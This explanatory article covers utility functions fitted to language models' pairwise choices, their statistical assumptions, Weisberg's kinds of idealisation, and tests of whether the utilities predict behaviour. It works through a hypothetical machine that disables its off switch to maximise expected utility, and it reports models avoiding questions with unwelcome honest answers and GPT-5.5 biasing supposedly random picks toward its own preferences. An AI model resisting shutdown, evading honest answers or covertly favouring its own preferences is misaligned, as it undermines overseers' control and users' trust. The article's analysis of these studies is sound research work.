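# Utility functions fitted to language models: Galilean, minimalist and multiple-model idealisation

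## How is a utility function fitted to a language model's choices?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome in a set, with higher numbers for the outcomes somebody prefers. Economists have long used such functions to describe people's choices. In the last few years, AI researchers have begun to fit them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this with thousands of other pairs, and look for the utility function that best reproduces the model's answers.

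The results have attracted attention because researchers have drawn conclusions from them such as that OpenAI's GPT-4o values the lives of people in some countries above the lives of people in others. A *utility fit* is the estimated function together with the statistical model used to estimate it. A *utility attribution* is a claim based on a fit, such as that the language model values x above y or that it acts on its utilities. Every fit simplifies the language model it describes. Philosophers of science call the deliberate introduction of a distortion into a model *idealisation*, and they recognise several justifications for it. Whether any of these applies to a given attribution depends on what the fit leaves out.

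### Preference and utility

Decision theorists write x ≻ y when someone prefers x to y, and x ∼ y when someone is indifferent between the two. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes x and y, one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x or x ∼ y holds. Someone who has no view on how a trip to Peru compares with a new piano has incomplete preferences, which is different from being indifferent between them. Preferences are *transitive* if x ≻ y and y ≻ z together imply x ≻ z, which rules out circular preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose method most later studies of this kind borrow, calls preferences *coherent* if they meet both conditions.

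A utility function is easy to build for a finite set of outcomes with coherent preferences. Each outcome's utility is the number of outcomes it is preferred to. If x is preferred to y (x ≻ y), then x is also preferred to everything y is preferred to. Its count includes y as well, so it is higher. If indifference is also transitive, a condition Mazeika and colleagues leave unstated, this gives a function U for which U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. No such function exists if the preferences form a circle (x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x), because it would require U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x).

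Numbers of this kind represent only the order of preferences. If 1, 2 and 3 represent somebody's preferences among three outcomes, then 1, 10 and 1,000 represent them equally well. The gaps between the numbers fitted to a language model look meaningful because the fit also uses how often the model makes each choice, along with an assumption about how that frequency relates to utility.

Researchers can infer a *revealed preference* from what someone chooses when the choice has consequences, or record a *stated preference* by asking which outcome the person would rather have. Mazeika and colleagues mostly record stated preferences. They ask a model to choose between outcomes such as "You receive a kayak", but its answer doesn't bring the outcome about. In what follows, saying that a language model "prefers" an outcome means only that its answers lean towards it.

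### Collecting the choices

The procedure of prompts and forced choices that produces the data is called *elicitation*. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, start from a list of 500 outcomes, each a short text. Some concern the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"), and many are addressed to the model ("You become a fry cook at McDonald's"). The outcomes range from receiving ten dollars to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

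The prompt presents two of these texts as Option A and Option B and describes them as observations about the state of the world. It includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", followed by an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

A single answer is weak evidence of a language model's preference, because the model samples its output and may answer differently the next time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question ten times with x as Option A and ten times with y as Option A, at the default setting for randomness (a temperature of 1.0), and pool the twenty answers. If sixteen favour x, they record 80% for that pair. They swap the order because some models tend to pick a particular letter regardless of the text beside it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) goes further by replacing A and B with two randomly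 drawn letters, running several wordings of the prompt in both orders, and discarding any answer that names neither letter.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair twenty times would take about 2.5 million queries per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead query 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and use earlier answers to choose later pairs. The first batch is random, with every outcome appearing in two pairs. After fitting utilities to those answers, they look for unqueried pairs that are both in the closest 10% by fitted utility and in the lowest 20% by how often their outcomes have appeared so far. If too few pairs qualify, they loosen the thresholds, and if there are still too few, they fill the batch of 500 with random pairs. They then query the model on the new batch, refit the utilities and repeat.

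This method avoids using twenty queries on a pair with an obvious answer, such as whether a model prefers less poverty to an asteroid. It reportedly gives a more accurate fit than random pairs do for the same number of queries. An optional last step adds answers for pairs the model wasn't asked about, where the fit already predicts the choice with high confidence. This is a little circular, but the added answers are not used in the scoring, which relies on separate, randomly drawn pairs.

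When the list is smaller, every pair can be compared. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same kind of fit to 144 scenarios about schooling and covers all 10,296 pairs.

### The Thurstonian model

The data now consist of a percentage for each pair. A ranking alone cannot explain a choice that goes one way 80% of the time, so the fit needs a theory of noise. The *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that the utility of each outcome x varies between occasions, following a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx². On each occasion the chooser draws one utility for x and another for y, then picks the outcome with the larger utility.

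If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that x wins is the probability that this difference exceeds zero:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, and larger inputs give values closer to 1. Fitting adjusts each outcome's mean and variance until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded percentages. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 parameters to estimate.

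Suppose x has mean 1.0, y has mean 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The variances sum to 1, and the square root of 1 is 1, so the formula gives Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. The fit therefore predicts that the model will choose x about 73 times in 100. If both variances were 2, the same gap in means would give Φ(0.3), or about 0.62. A lopsided split between two outcomes can therefore reflect a wide gap in means or small variances, and only comparisons with other outcomes can separate the two.

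The scale is partly a convention. Adding the same constant to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. Researchers also choose the form of the noise. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the Thurstonian model with every variance fixed at 1, on 500 items and 12,500 comparisons. Others use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), an acoustics paper, gives the Bradley–Terry probability that x, with score sx, beats y, with score sy, as e^sx / (e^sx + e^sy). The same 73% choice from the example corresponds to a utility gap of 0.60 with variances of 0.5, 0.85 with variances of 1, and 0.97 under Bradley–Terry.

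No version of this formula can fit certain patterns of choice. Suppose the model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 80% of the time. The formula gives a more than a 50% chance of being chosen over b only if a has the higher mean. So a's mean would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's, which is impossible whatever the variances. If the three variances are equal, the best fit sets all three means equal and predicts 50% for every pair, which misses each recorded figure by 30 percentage points. A strict ranking of the three options can predict the more frequent choice in at most two of the three pairs.

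A good fit is evidence that the language model's choices follow an underlying order. The Thurstonian model can account for many inconsistent choices between options of similar utility, but it cannot account for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choices with no underlying order would contain many such cycles.

### How coherent the choices are

Mazeika and colleagues report preferences for 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, from about half a billion parameters up to GPT-4o, though their appendix lists more than thirty models for "most experiments". The paper has two versions, one from February 2025 and a later one that they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The procedure and the main claims are the same in both. The later version adds figures for GPT-4o and for a baseline that chooses between "A" and "B" by coin flip, which make the results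 much easier to judge.

Completeness is awkward to test with a prompt that demands an answer, because a model that always answers will look as though it always has a view. As a stand-in the authors use average confidence, the share of the twenty answers that go to the more popular option. GPT-4o reaches 90.3%. The coin-flipping baseline scores 58.7%, which may look high for a coin, but twenty flips seldom split ten and ten, and the larger side averages about 59%. GPT-4o stands far above that level. (The lowest possible score is 50%, which a model would get by answering "A" every time.)

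To test transitivity, the paper draws random triples of outcomes and estimates how often the choices form a cycle. Both versions put this below 1% for the largest models. That is hard to reconcile with the later version's figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% on the base-10 scale used in the paper's chart. Perhaps other models do better, but 2.5% is the safer figure for GPT-4o. The baseline's −0.484 is about 33%, which is slightly odd because three fair coin flips would form a cycle only 25% of the time. The handling of ties may explain the difference. Either way, the rate is much lower for GPT-4o than for the baseline.

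The third measure is *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct predictions the fit makes on choices not used in fitting. GPT-4o's fit scores 92.0%, against 50.3% for the coin. Accuracy rises with "scale", which here means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and not its size. The MMLU score has a correlation of 75.6% with held-out accuracy, 87.3% with confidence and −78.7% with the frequency of circles.

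What does 92% amount to? The authors first reduce each held-out pair to its majority answer, so the figure concerns direction only. A fit that predicts 55% where the model chose x every time still counts as correct. And because the test pairs are random, many of them presumably set a very good outcome against a very bad one. The coin is also an undemanding rival. A program that ranked the 500 sentences by how cheerful they sound would produce hardly any circles and would also get an excellent fit. High accuracy establishes that the answers follow a common order, which is more than many people expected of language models, and it leaves open where the order comes from. (Mazeika and colleagues do look inside the models for an answer, with probes trained on their internal activations.)

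The finding has held up on newer systems. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the Thurstonian fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with separate lists of outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. Across the 28 fits, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889. They report that their transitivity checks also passed.

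*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which films models prefer, counts the circles among all triples of films for which the data include all three pairs. It compares this count with two benchmarks, the number expected from fair coin tosses and the number expected if the fitted Bradley–Terry model were exactly right and circles arose only from noise. The second benchmark improves on coin tosses alone because choices that follow a utility function with some noise will occasionally form a circle among films of nearly equal utility. Circles are therefore evidence against a utility function only if there are more of them than noise alone would produce.

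### What the fit simplifies

Fitting a utility function to a language model's behaviour involves six simplifications. They are numbered here because different arguments about what a fit can support depend on different ones.

1. One fixed ranking for all contexts. Each outcome gets a single mean and a single variance, whatever conversation the question appears in. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, altering spelling and punctuation, rewording the question, relabelling the options, and placing the question after long software-engineering logs. The fitted means correlated strongly throughout. All of these changes leave the choice itself alone, however, and so they test the wrapping more than the situation.

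2. Independent normal noise. The formula assumes that the utilities of two outcomes vary separately. Imagine a model that always picks "You receive $11" over "You receive $10". Whatever makes small sums more attractive on one occasion does so for both, so the choice can be certain although the two utilities are nearly equal. Independent noise allows this only if both variances are close to zero, and then all the wavering in comparisons with a third outcome has to come from that third outcome. The normal curve is an assumption as well, and the groups that use Bradley–Terry make a different one.

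3. Order effects averaged away. Pooling both orders turns a model that always answers "A" into one that is split 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues defend this on the ground that models answer "A" regardless when they are indifferent, and they show that fits improve once the orders are pooled. The fit itself keeps no trace of the habit.

4. Outcomes reduced to short texts. A sentence such as "cancer has been cured" leaves the rest of the world to the reader. In the later version Mazeika and colleagues concede that a model which already believes that cancer has been cured may give this outcome a low utility, because it would change nothing. Fits to two different models may therefore concern different outcomes under the same words.

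5. A choice forced where the model might decline. Indifference, a gap in preferences and a reluctance to rank human lives at all are different conditions, and the answers "A" and "B" have no room for the difference. Researchers who do meet refusals tend to discard them. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of current models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, drops every refusal and every unreadable reply before it fits a Bradley–Terry model. It also switches off the models' step-by-step thinking and asks only for a brief reason before the pick.

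6. One agent behind all the answers. The fit for a single model pools about 179,000 separate replies as if one chooser had given them all. But a language model can speak as many characters, or *personas*, depending on its prompt. When Mazeika and colleagues opened the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities to the answers, the simulated Bernie Sanders and the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had utilities that correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and the simulated Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.

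## What are Galilean, minimalist and multiple-model idealisation?

A simplification can be a sensible shortcut, a harmless omission or a serious mistake, depending on why a researcher makes it. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2007) set out an influential scheme that sorts idealisations by their justification into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-model. *Idealization*, a later review by Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), kept the same three kinds.

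Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, contrasts idealisations with hypotheses. Modellers who idealise know from the start that the assumption is false and keep it because it is useful, whereas someone who proposes a hypothesis thinks it may be true and drops it on learning that it is false.

The distinction between an idealisation and a hypothesis matters for utility fits because some of their assumptions could be either. Nobody believes that the utilities of all 500 outcomes have a variance of exactly 1, so fixing the variances at 1 is an idealisation. Treating all of a model's answers as the work of one agent could be an idealisation or a hypothesis. If a researcher believes that GPT-4o really has a single set of values, that belief is a hypothesis, and evidence that the model's choices shift with its persona counts directly against it.

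### Three reasons for distorting a model

In *Galilean idealisation*, scientists deliberately distort a problem that is too hard to solve as it stands. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance. He had no vacuum, so he used the least resistant medium available and assumed that bodies would fall in roughly the same way with no resistance. The distortion is justified only until scientists can do without it. As computers and mathematics improve, they should put back what they left out, with the ultimate aim of a complete and accurate representation.

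Weisberg's example is from chemistry. A molecule's wavefunction describes the state of its electrons, and chemists use it to calculate properties such as the molecule's energy. Schrödinger's equation determines the wavefunction, but chemists can't solve it exactly for a molecule with many electrons. A common first approximation treats each electron as moving in the average field of all the others, although electrons really respond to one another from moment to moment. Better computers have let chemists correct for this step by step. Because they know which equation they are approximating, they also know in which direction to improve. (Philosophers disagree about how much of this removal, or *de-idealisation*, a scientist has to achieve. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a looser standard than full reversal.)

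In *minimalist idealisation*, scientists keep only the *difference-makers*, the causal factors without which the phenomenon would not have occurred as it did. For example, Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas doubles when its volume halves at constant temperature. In the idealised model behind the law, gas molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules do, but at low pressure, including the collisions would not change the prediction. Scientists would have no reason to add them even with a more powerful computer, because a model with collisions would explain Boyle's law no better. The philosopher Michael Strevens finds such false assumptions informative because they show which factors are irrelevant.

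In *multiple-model idealisation*, scientists build several incompatible models of the same thing, "not expecting a single best model to be generated", as Weisberg puts it. For example, the US National Weather Service uses three forecasting models with incompatible assumptions because it has found this gives the most accurate predictions. Scientists often use several models because their goals conflict. Making a model more precise can make it less general, as the biologist Richard Levins argued in the 1960s, so scientists who want both may need two models. Better computers don't remove such trade-offs, so the models' distortions may be permanent.

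### What the modeller is aiming for

Each justification goes with a goal for the finished model. Weisberg calls this goal a *representational ideal*, meaning a standard for what a model should include and how closely it should match its target. He describes five, and the right-hand column of the table below shows how each applies to utility models.

| Ideal | What makes one model better than another | A utility model that someone might build with this aim |
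|---|---|---|
| COMPLETENESS | It includes more of the target's properties and their causes, and represents them more accurately | A fit that adds the effects of context, option order and persona |
| SIMPLICITY | It includes as little as possible while still behaving roughly like the target | A ranking of ten outcomes, for teaching the idea |
| 1-CAUSAL | It includes the main causes of the phenomenon and nothing else | A fit with utilities alone, if utilities drive the choices |
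| MAXOUT | Its output is more precise and accurate, however it produces that output | Whichever statistical model best predicts held-out choices |
| P-GENERAL | It covers more possible targets, including ones that don't exist | A theory of any agent that maximises expected utility |

COMPLETENESS is the ideal behind Galilean idealisation. Scientists may never reach it, but they can use it to judge whether a change improves a model. Minimalists pursue 1-CAUSAL. Adding a true but unimportant detail to a model, such as the collisions in Boyle's gas, improves it by the standard of COMPLETENESS but makes it worse by the standard of 1-CAUSAL.

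Multiple-model idealisation is not tied to any particular representational ideal. A biologist might pursue MAXOUT with one model of a fishery and P-GENERAL with another, while the National Weather Service pursues MAXOUT with all three of its models.

### One equation with three justifications

Chemists often describe the vibration of two bonded atoms as if a spring connected them. The energy stored in the spring is ½k(r − r₀)², where r is the distance between the atoms, r₀ is that distance at rest, and k is the stiffness of the spring. The description is false because an ideal spring pulls back harder the further it stretches, while a chemical bond breaks if it stretches too far.

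According to Weisberg, the kind of idealisation depends on why a chemist uses the spring, which the equation alone can't show. One chemist may use it because a fuller calculation is too difficult for now, which is Galilean idealisation. Another may argue that a spring-like restoring force is the main cause of the vibration and that the rest is detail, which is minimalist idealisation. A third may use the spring as one of several models of the bond, each useful for different purposes, which is multiple-model idealisation. The three would react differently to a better calculation. The Galilean chemist would replace the spring with it, the minimalist would see no need for it, and the third would keep it alongside the others.

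Mäki thinks that "kinds of idealisation" is the wrong description, and speaks of different functions that an idealisation can perform. This is close to a verbal disagreement, since both philosophers look to the modeller's purpose. More usefully, he separates a false assumption from the claims that people make with its help. An economist who studies a country as if it had no foreign trade doesn't believe that its exports are zero. The economist may be claiming any of the following:

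- Negligibility: the country's trade is too small to matter for the purpose at hand.
- Applicability: the model covers only countries with little or no trade.
- Tractability: the assumption makes the mathematics manageable.
- Early step: a later version of the model will drop the assumption.

The Thurstonian model assumes that the utilities of two outcomes vary independently. A tractability, negligibility or applicability claim about this assumption can be true although the assumption is false. The tractability claim is easy to support, because with 500 outcomes the model could include 124,750 correlations, and nobody has to know how large they are to make the claim. A negligibility claim is much harder to support, because it requires showing that including those correlations would change the predicted choices very little. An applicability claim might exclude pairs of very similar outcomes,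 such as receiving $10 and receiving $11.

### Classifying the uses of a utility fit

The vibrating bond example suggests that we can classify a use of a utility fit by the reason its users give for the fit's distortions, or would have to give for their conclusion to follow. That reason determines what evidence to ask for.

Weisberg's examples come from the natural sciences. The closest application to computing appears to be *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), which describes its models from theoretical computer science as mostly minimalist and multiple-model. Applying the scheme to utility fits goes beyond both works, and Mazeika and colleagues don't describe their method in these terms. The reason to apply it is that researchers can use the same fit to support quite different conclusions. A fit might assume, for example, that GPT-4o has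 one fixed ranking of outcomes in every context.

Suppose a researcher assumes a fixed ranking because repeating the queries in many contexts would cost too much. To justify this as a Galilean idealisation, the researcher has to show a principled way of removing the assumption, such as a richer fit in which utilities can vary with context. The researcher doesn't have to show that context is unimportant. As the researcher adds detail, the fit should come closer to GPT-4o's actual choices, and the original utilities should turn out to have been roughly right. If the utilities change completely with each addition, there is no reason to think the first set approximated anything.

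Another researcher treats the fit as a minimalist idealisation, saying that context hardly matters and that GPT-4o chooses as it does because of how much it values each outcome. This claim needs evidence of two things. First, changing whatever the utilities stand for inside GPT-4o must change its choices in the way the fit predicts. Second, including the omitted factors must leave the predictions almost unchanged. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the search for harmless distortions as the standard way to justify idealised explanations, but disputes the approach.

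Accurate predictions aren't enough for a model to pass this test. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* discusses two computer models of the beech forest that covered much of central Europe before extensive human settlement. Both reproduce the forest's patchwork of trees at different stages of growth. In the simpler model, patches form because a falling beech exposes its northern neighbour to strong sunlight, and the neighbour dies. The other model adds tree height and occasional storms, and its storms make neighbouring patches develop in step. The simpler model leaves out storms, so ecologists could not have discovered their effect by checking how well it reproduced the patchwork.

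Weisberg proposes a way to score the similarity between a model and its target. He divides their features into attributes, such as patchiness, and mechanisms, such as the sunlight effect. If every feature has the same weight, the score for a minimal model comes to:

score = shared features / (shared features + features that only the model has)

Features that only the target has don't lower the score, since a minimal model should leave things out. But at least one of the shared mechanisms must also be a main cause in the target.

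Suppose a utility fit reproduces four attributes of a language model's choices, such as the rarity of circular preferences. It also contains one mechanism: each outcome has a value, and these values determine the choice. If the language model has this mechanism too, the score is 5/5. If it has nothing like it, the score is still 4/5, but the fit fails the extra condition and is therefore not a minimal model.

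A third researcher makes separate fits for GPT-4o as an ordinary assistant, as a simulated Bernie Sanders and as a simulated Donald Trump, and doesn't ask which of them is correct. To defend this as multiple-model idealisation, the researcher needs to show that each fit does some job better than the others, and explain why no single fit could do all the jobs as well. If one larger fit with the persona as an input would do just as well, the separate fits are only a convenience until somebody builds it, which makes them Galilean. Presenting one fit and remarking that every model is partial doesn't count as multiple-model idealisation either.

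A single use of a fitted utility function can involve more than one kind of idealisation. A researcher might fix all variances at 1 for convenience, and average away order effects because they believe a habit of answering "A" has nothing to do with values. The first decision is Galilean and the second is minimalist, and each needs its own evidence.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about lotteries, which assign probabilities to several outcomes, as well as about single outcomes. An agent that maximises *expected utility* values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it values a 50–50 chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 at 3. The measured utilities of lotteries were closer to these averages in larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly show the hallmarks of expected utility maximisers.

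A fitted utility function can describe how a model's answers relate to each other, whatever causes those answers. But "Utility Engineering" also proposes a research programme of "utility control". If the aim is to change a model's behaviour by changing its utilities, the programme assumes that utilities are among the main causes of that behaviour, which is a minimalist claim. The lottery results can't establish this on their own, because they compare one set of answers with another.

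### Uses that need none of the three

A company might want to predict which of two options its chatbot will pick. It tries several statistical models and keeps the one that predicts the most held-out choices. If a neural network that nobody understands predicted better than a utility function, the company would use the network. Its ideal is MAXOUT. Its idealisation is not Galilean, because it has no plans to make the model more complete. Nor is it minimalist, because the company makes no claim about what causes the choices, or multiple-model, because it keeps only one model.

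This use is legitimate, and held-out accuracy, such as the 92.0% for GPT-4o's fit, is the right test for it. Problems arise when someone validates a fit by its output and then uses it to explain why GPT-4o makes its choices. The chemist Roald Hoffmann and two colleagues, whom Weisberg quotes, made a similar distinction in the 1990s. They thought simpler models were valuable for understanding, even when other models predict more, but that simplicity might not matter when prediction is the only goal.

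Mäki says that an idealised model can also serve as a *benchmark*, which scientists compare with the world to find and explain the deviations. The study of film preferences used its Bradley–Terry fit partly as a benchmark for judging the number of circles.

### Models of what is possible

In *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, Rohwer and Rice (2013) argue that Weisberg's scheme lacks a fourth kind of idealisation. Their main example is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight over food or mates. This was puzzling, because natural selection among individuals would seem to favour fierce fighters. Biologists commonly explained the restraint as good for the species.

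In the game, animals compete in pairs for a resource worth V. Hawks fight until they win or get injured, and an injured Hawk loses C. Doves retreat from Hawks and split the resource with other Doves. Suppose V is 2 and C is 8. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 8, so each averages −3. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, while two Doves get 1 each.

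Both types spread when rare, since a single Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the others get 1, and a single Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the others average −3. The population is stable when the proportion of Hawks is V/C, here one quarter. At that point Hawks average 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 2 = 0.75, and Doves average 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Selection among individuals can therefore maintain a good deal of restraint.

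The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and meets in random pairs. Rohwer and Rice argue that these assumptions don't fit any of the three kinds:

- They are not Galilean, because making the game more realistic would not help it do its job. The aim is to show that restraint is possible across very different populations.
- They are not minimalist, because the biologists don't claim to have isolated the actual causes of restraint in any species.
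- They are not a case of multiple-model idealisation, because one model is enough.

Rohwer and Rice call this *hypothetical pattern idealisation*. Biologists can use the game to answer a "how possibly" question, so it helps them understand restraint without explaining how it evolved in any particular species.

This adds to the scheme more than it refutes it. As Rohwer and Rice acknowledge, Weisberg never claimed that his list was exhaustive, and his ideal of P-GENERAL already describes much of what the biologists wanted. In his later essay, Weisberg sets a separate test for how-possibly models. They must reproduce the target's attributes, but modellers don't have to show that the target shares their mechanisms. This test is much weaker than the minimalist one, which seems a good reason to keep the fourth kind separate.

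Some utility models of AI agents are of this fourth kind. For example, a machine might get a utility of 1 if it sorts every parcel in a warehouse and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch reduces its utility by 0.02. Its expected utility is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it. If it maximises expected utility, it will disable the switch. The example shows how a machine with no desire to survive could still resist being switched off. It doesn't depend on any existing AI system having a utility function, so it is not evidence that any existing system will resist.

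A utility fit is normally different, because researchers estimate it from the recorded choices of a particular language model and use it to describe that model. They could also use it to argue that a system trained on text can have orderly preferences, but the recorded choices would already show that this is possible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) considers another how-possibly use, in which the language model is the model and human language is the target.

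Combining the two kinds of utility model requires a claim about what causes a language model's behaviour, and that claim has to pass the minimalist test. Suppose GPT-4o's fit gives a high utility to finishing its tasks. It would follow, as with the imaginary parcel-sorting machine, that GPT-4o will resist being switched off, but only if GPT-4o acts on its fitted utilities as the machine does.

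## How far do fitted utilities predict behaviour beyond the choices they were fitted to?

If a language model acts on its fitted utilities, they should predict more than its answers to the questionnaire they were fitted to. Researchers can test this in three ways, each less similar to the questionnaire than the one before. The first uses new pairs of options from the same list, in the same prompt. The second uses other kinds of choice, such as a free-text answer, a recommendation to a user, or a move in an economic game. The third measures what the model does when nobody asks it for a preference, such as how well it writes an essay.

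Fitted utilities that predict one kind of behaviour may not predict behaviour less similar to the choices they were fitted to. For example, someone who ranks Bach above Mozart in every survey will probably choose a Bach concert over a Mozart one, but may not type faster with Bach on the radio.

### New pairs from the same questionnaire

Fitted utilities predict choices on new pairs very well. For the seven models that Zhou and Ackerman studied, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 overall, ranging from 0.921 for the list about policies to 0.986 for the list about religions.

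Each outcome about religion combines a religion with a number of people saved, from 1 to 1,000. In the fitted rankings of all seven models, the top three outcomes save 1,000 people and the bottom three save one. A rule such as "prefer more lives to fewer" would therefore predict many of the answers without any information about how a model ranks religions. The policies have no numbers attached, so the result of 0.921 for them is more impressive.

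### Other kinds of choice

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities also predict free-text answers. For example, they asked models which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, then checked whether the painting named had the highest fitted utility of all the candidates. For the largest models, answers to such questions matched the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

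This is harder than predicting a choice between two options. With twenty paintings, random guessing would succeed only 5% of the time, and naming the second-best option earns no credit. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. However, the model is still being asked for a preference, and its answer has no effect on any painting. A model that names the most famous painting in both formats would score highly without using utilities. The result is therefore better evidence that two ways of asking for a preference agree than that utilities guide decisions.

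Giving advice to a user is even less like answering the questionnaire. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 entities that a user might donate to. They asked each model to choose between the two entities in every possible pair (2,556 pairs), five times per pair. They then scored the entities, in effect, by counting wins, which gives a utility function without the Thurstonian model's assumptions about noise.

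In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two entities to give it to. The ranking from these answers was almost the same as the preference ranking, with a rank correlation between 0.94 and 0.98 for the five models. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

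The two questions are similar, though. The preference question was which entity has "the most positive impact on the world", and the user with $100,000 wanted more of it to go to "more useful" entities. A model could answer both from its beliefs about which entities do the most good, even if it had no preference about who gets the money. Still, a ranking from one conversation predicted the advice in another, which matters to anyone who might follow that advice.

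Neither the museum question nor the donation question has consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to change this by making 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. The model wrote its choice on the first line and then did the work. There were three experiments:

- Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer version containing twice as many items.
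- Models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real questions from the website Quora.
- Models chose between two professional assignments from GDPval, a set of work tasks from different occupations. Wang and colleagues cut off the work after 300 tokens (a couple of hundred words), but the models didn't know this would happen.

The models' choices were orderly. At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was typically large enough that it would choose the favourite 97% of the time. More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the questions.

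Wang and colleagues fitted new Bradley–Terry scores to the task choices themselves, so these results don't show that a utility fit can predict what a model will choose to do. To test prediction, someone could ask a model which tasks it would rather do, fit utilities to its answers, and check whether those utilities predict which tasks it picks when it has to do the work.

Wang and colleagues let the models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to compose questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine types of question written by people. What models write when they are free to choose therefore seems to predict which questions they pick. But the models also preferred well-written prompts, so the difference in who wrote the questions may partly explain the result.

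*Social Priors* (2026) reuses this design with 60 tasks and adds an option to decline, whose utility is fixed at zero. A negative utility then means the model would rather do nothing than do the task. Choices between two tasks can't show this, because a model can prefer one task to another even when it would rather do neither.

A user may also want a choice that doesn't depend on the model's preferences. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends in Los Angeles asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

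When GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time and use its digits as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53. It often decided which digits meant which activity after seeing them. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

The predictor here was a direct rating, not a utility fitted to choices. Betley and colleagues also couldn't rule out that models were steering the friends towards what was best for them, because ratings of the friends' welfare were very similar to the preference ratings.

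### Writing quality

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model does better work when doing so could bring about an outcome it ranks highly. They gave their seven models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in two versions, identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other named one from the bottom third.

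Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and could declare a tie. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner. Zhou and Ackerman also ran several comparisons that didn't depend on whether the utilities motivated the models, to check that the method could detect a difference in quality.

| Comparison | Pairs won by the first version, ties excluded | 95% interval |
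|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-utility version did no better than chance overall and had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. When both versions promised the same outcome, adding a direct appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28. So the models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement.

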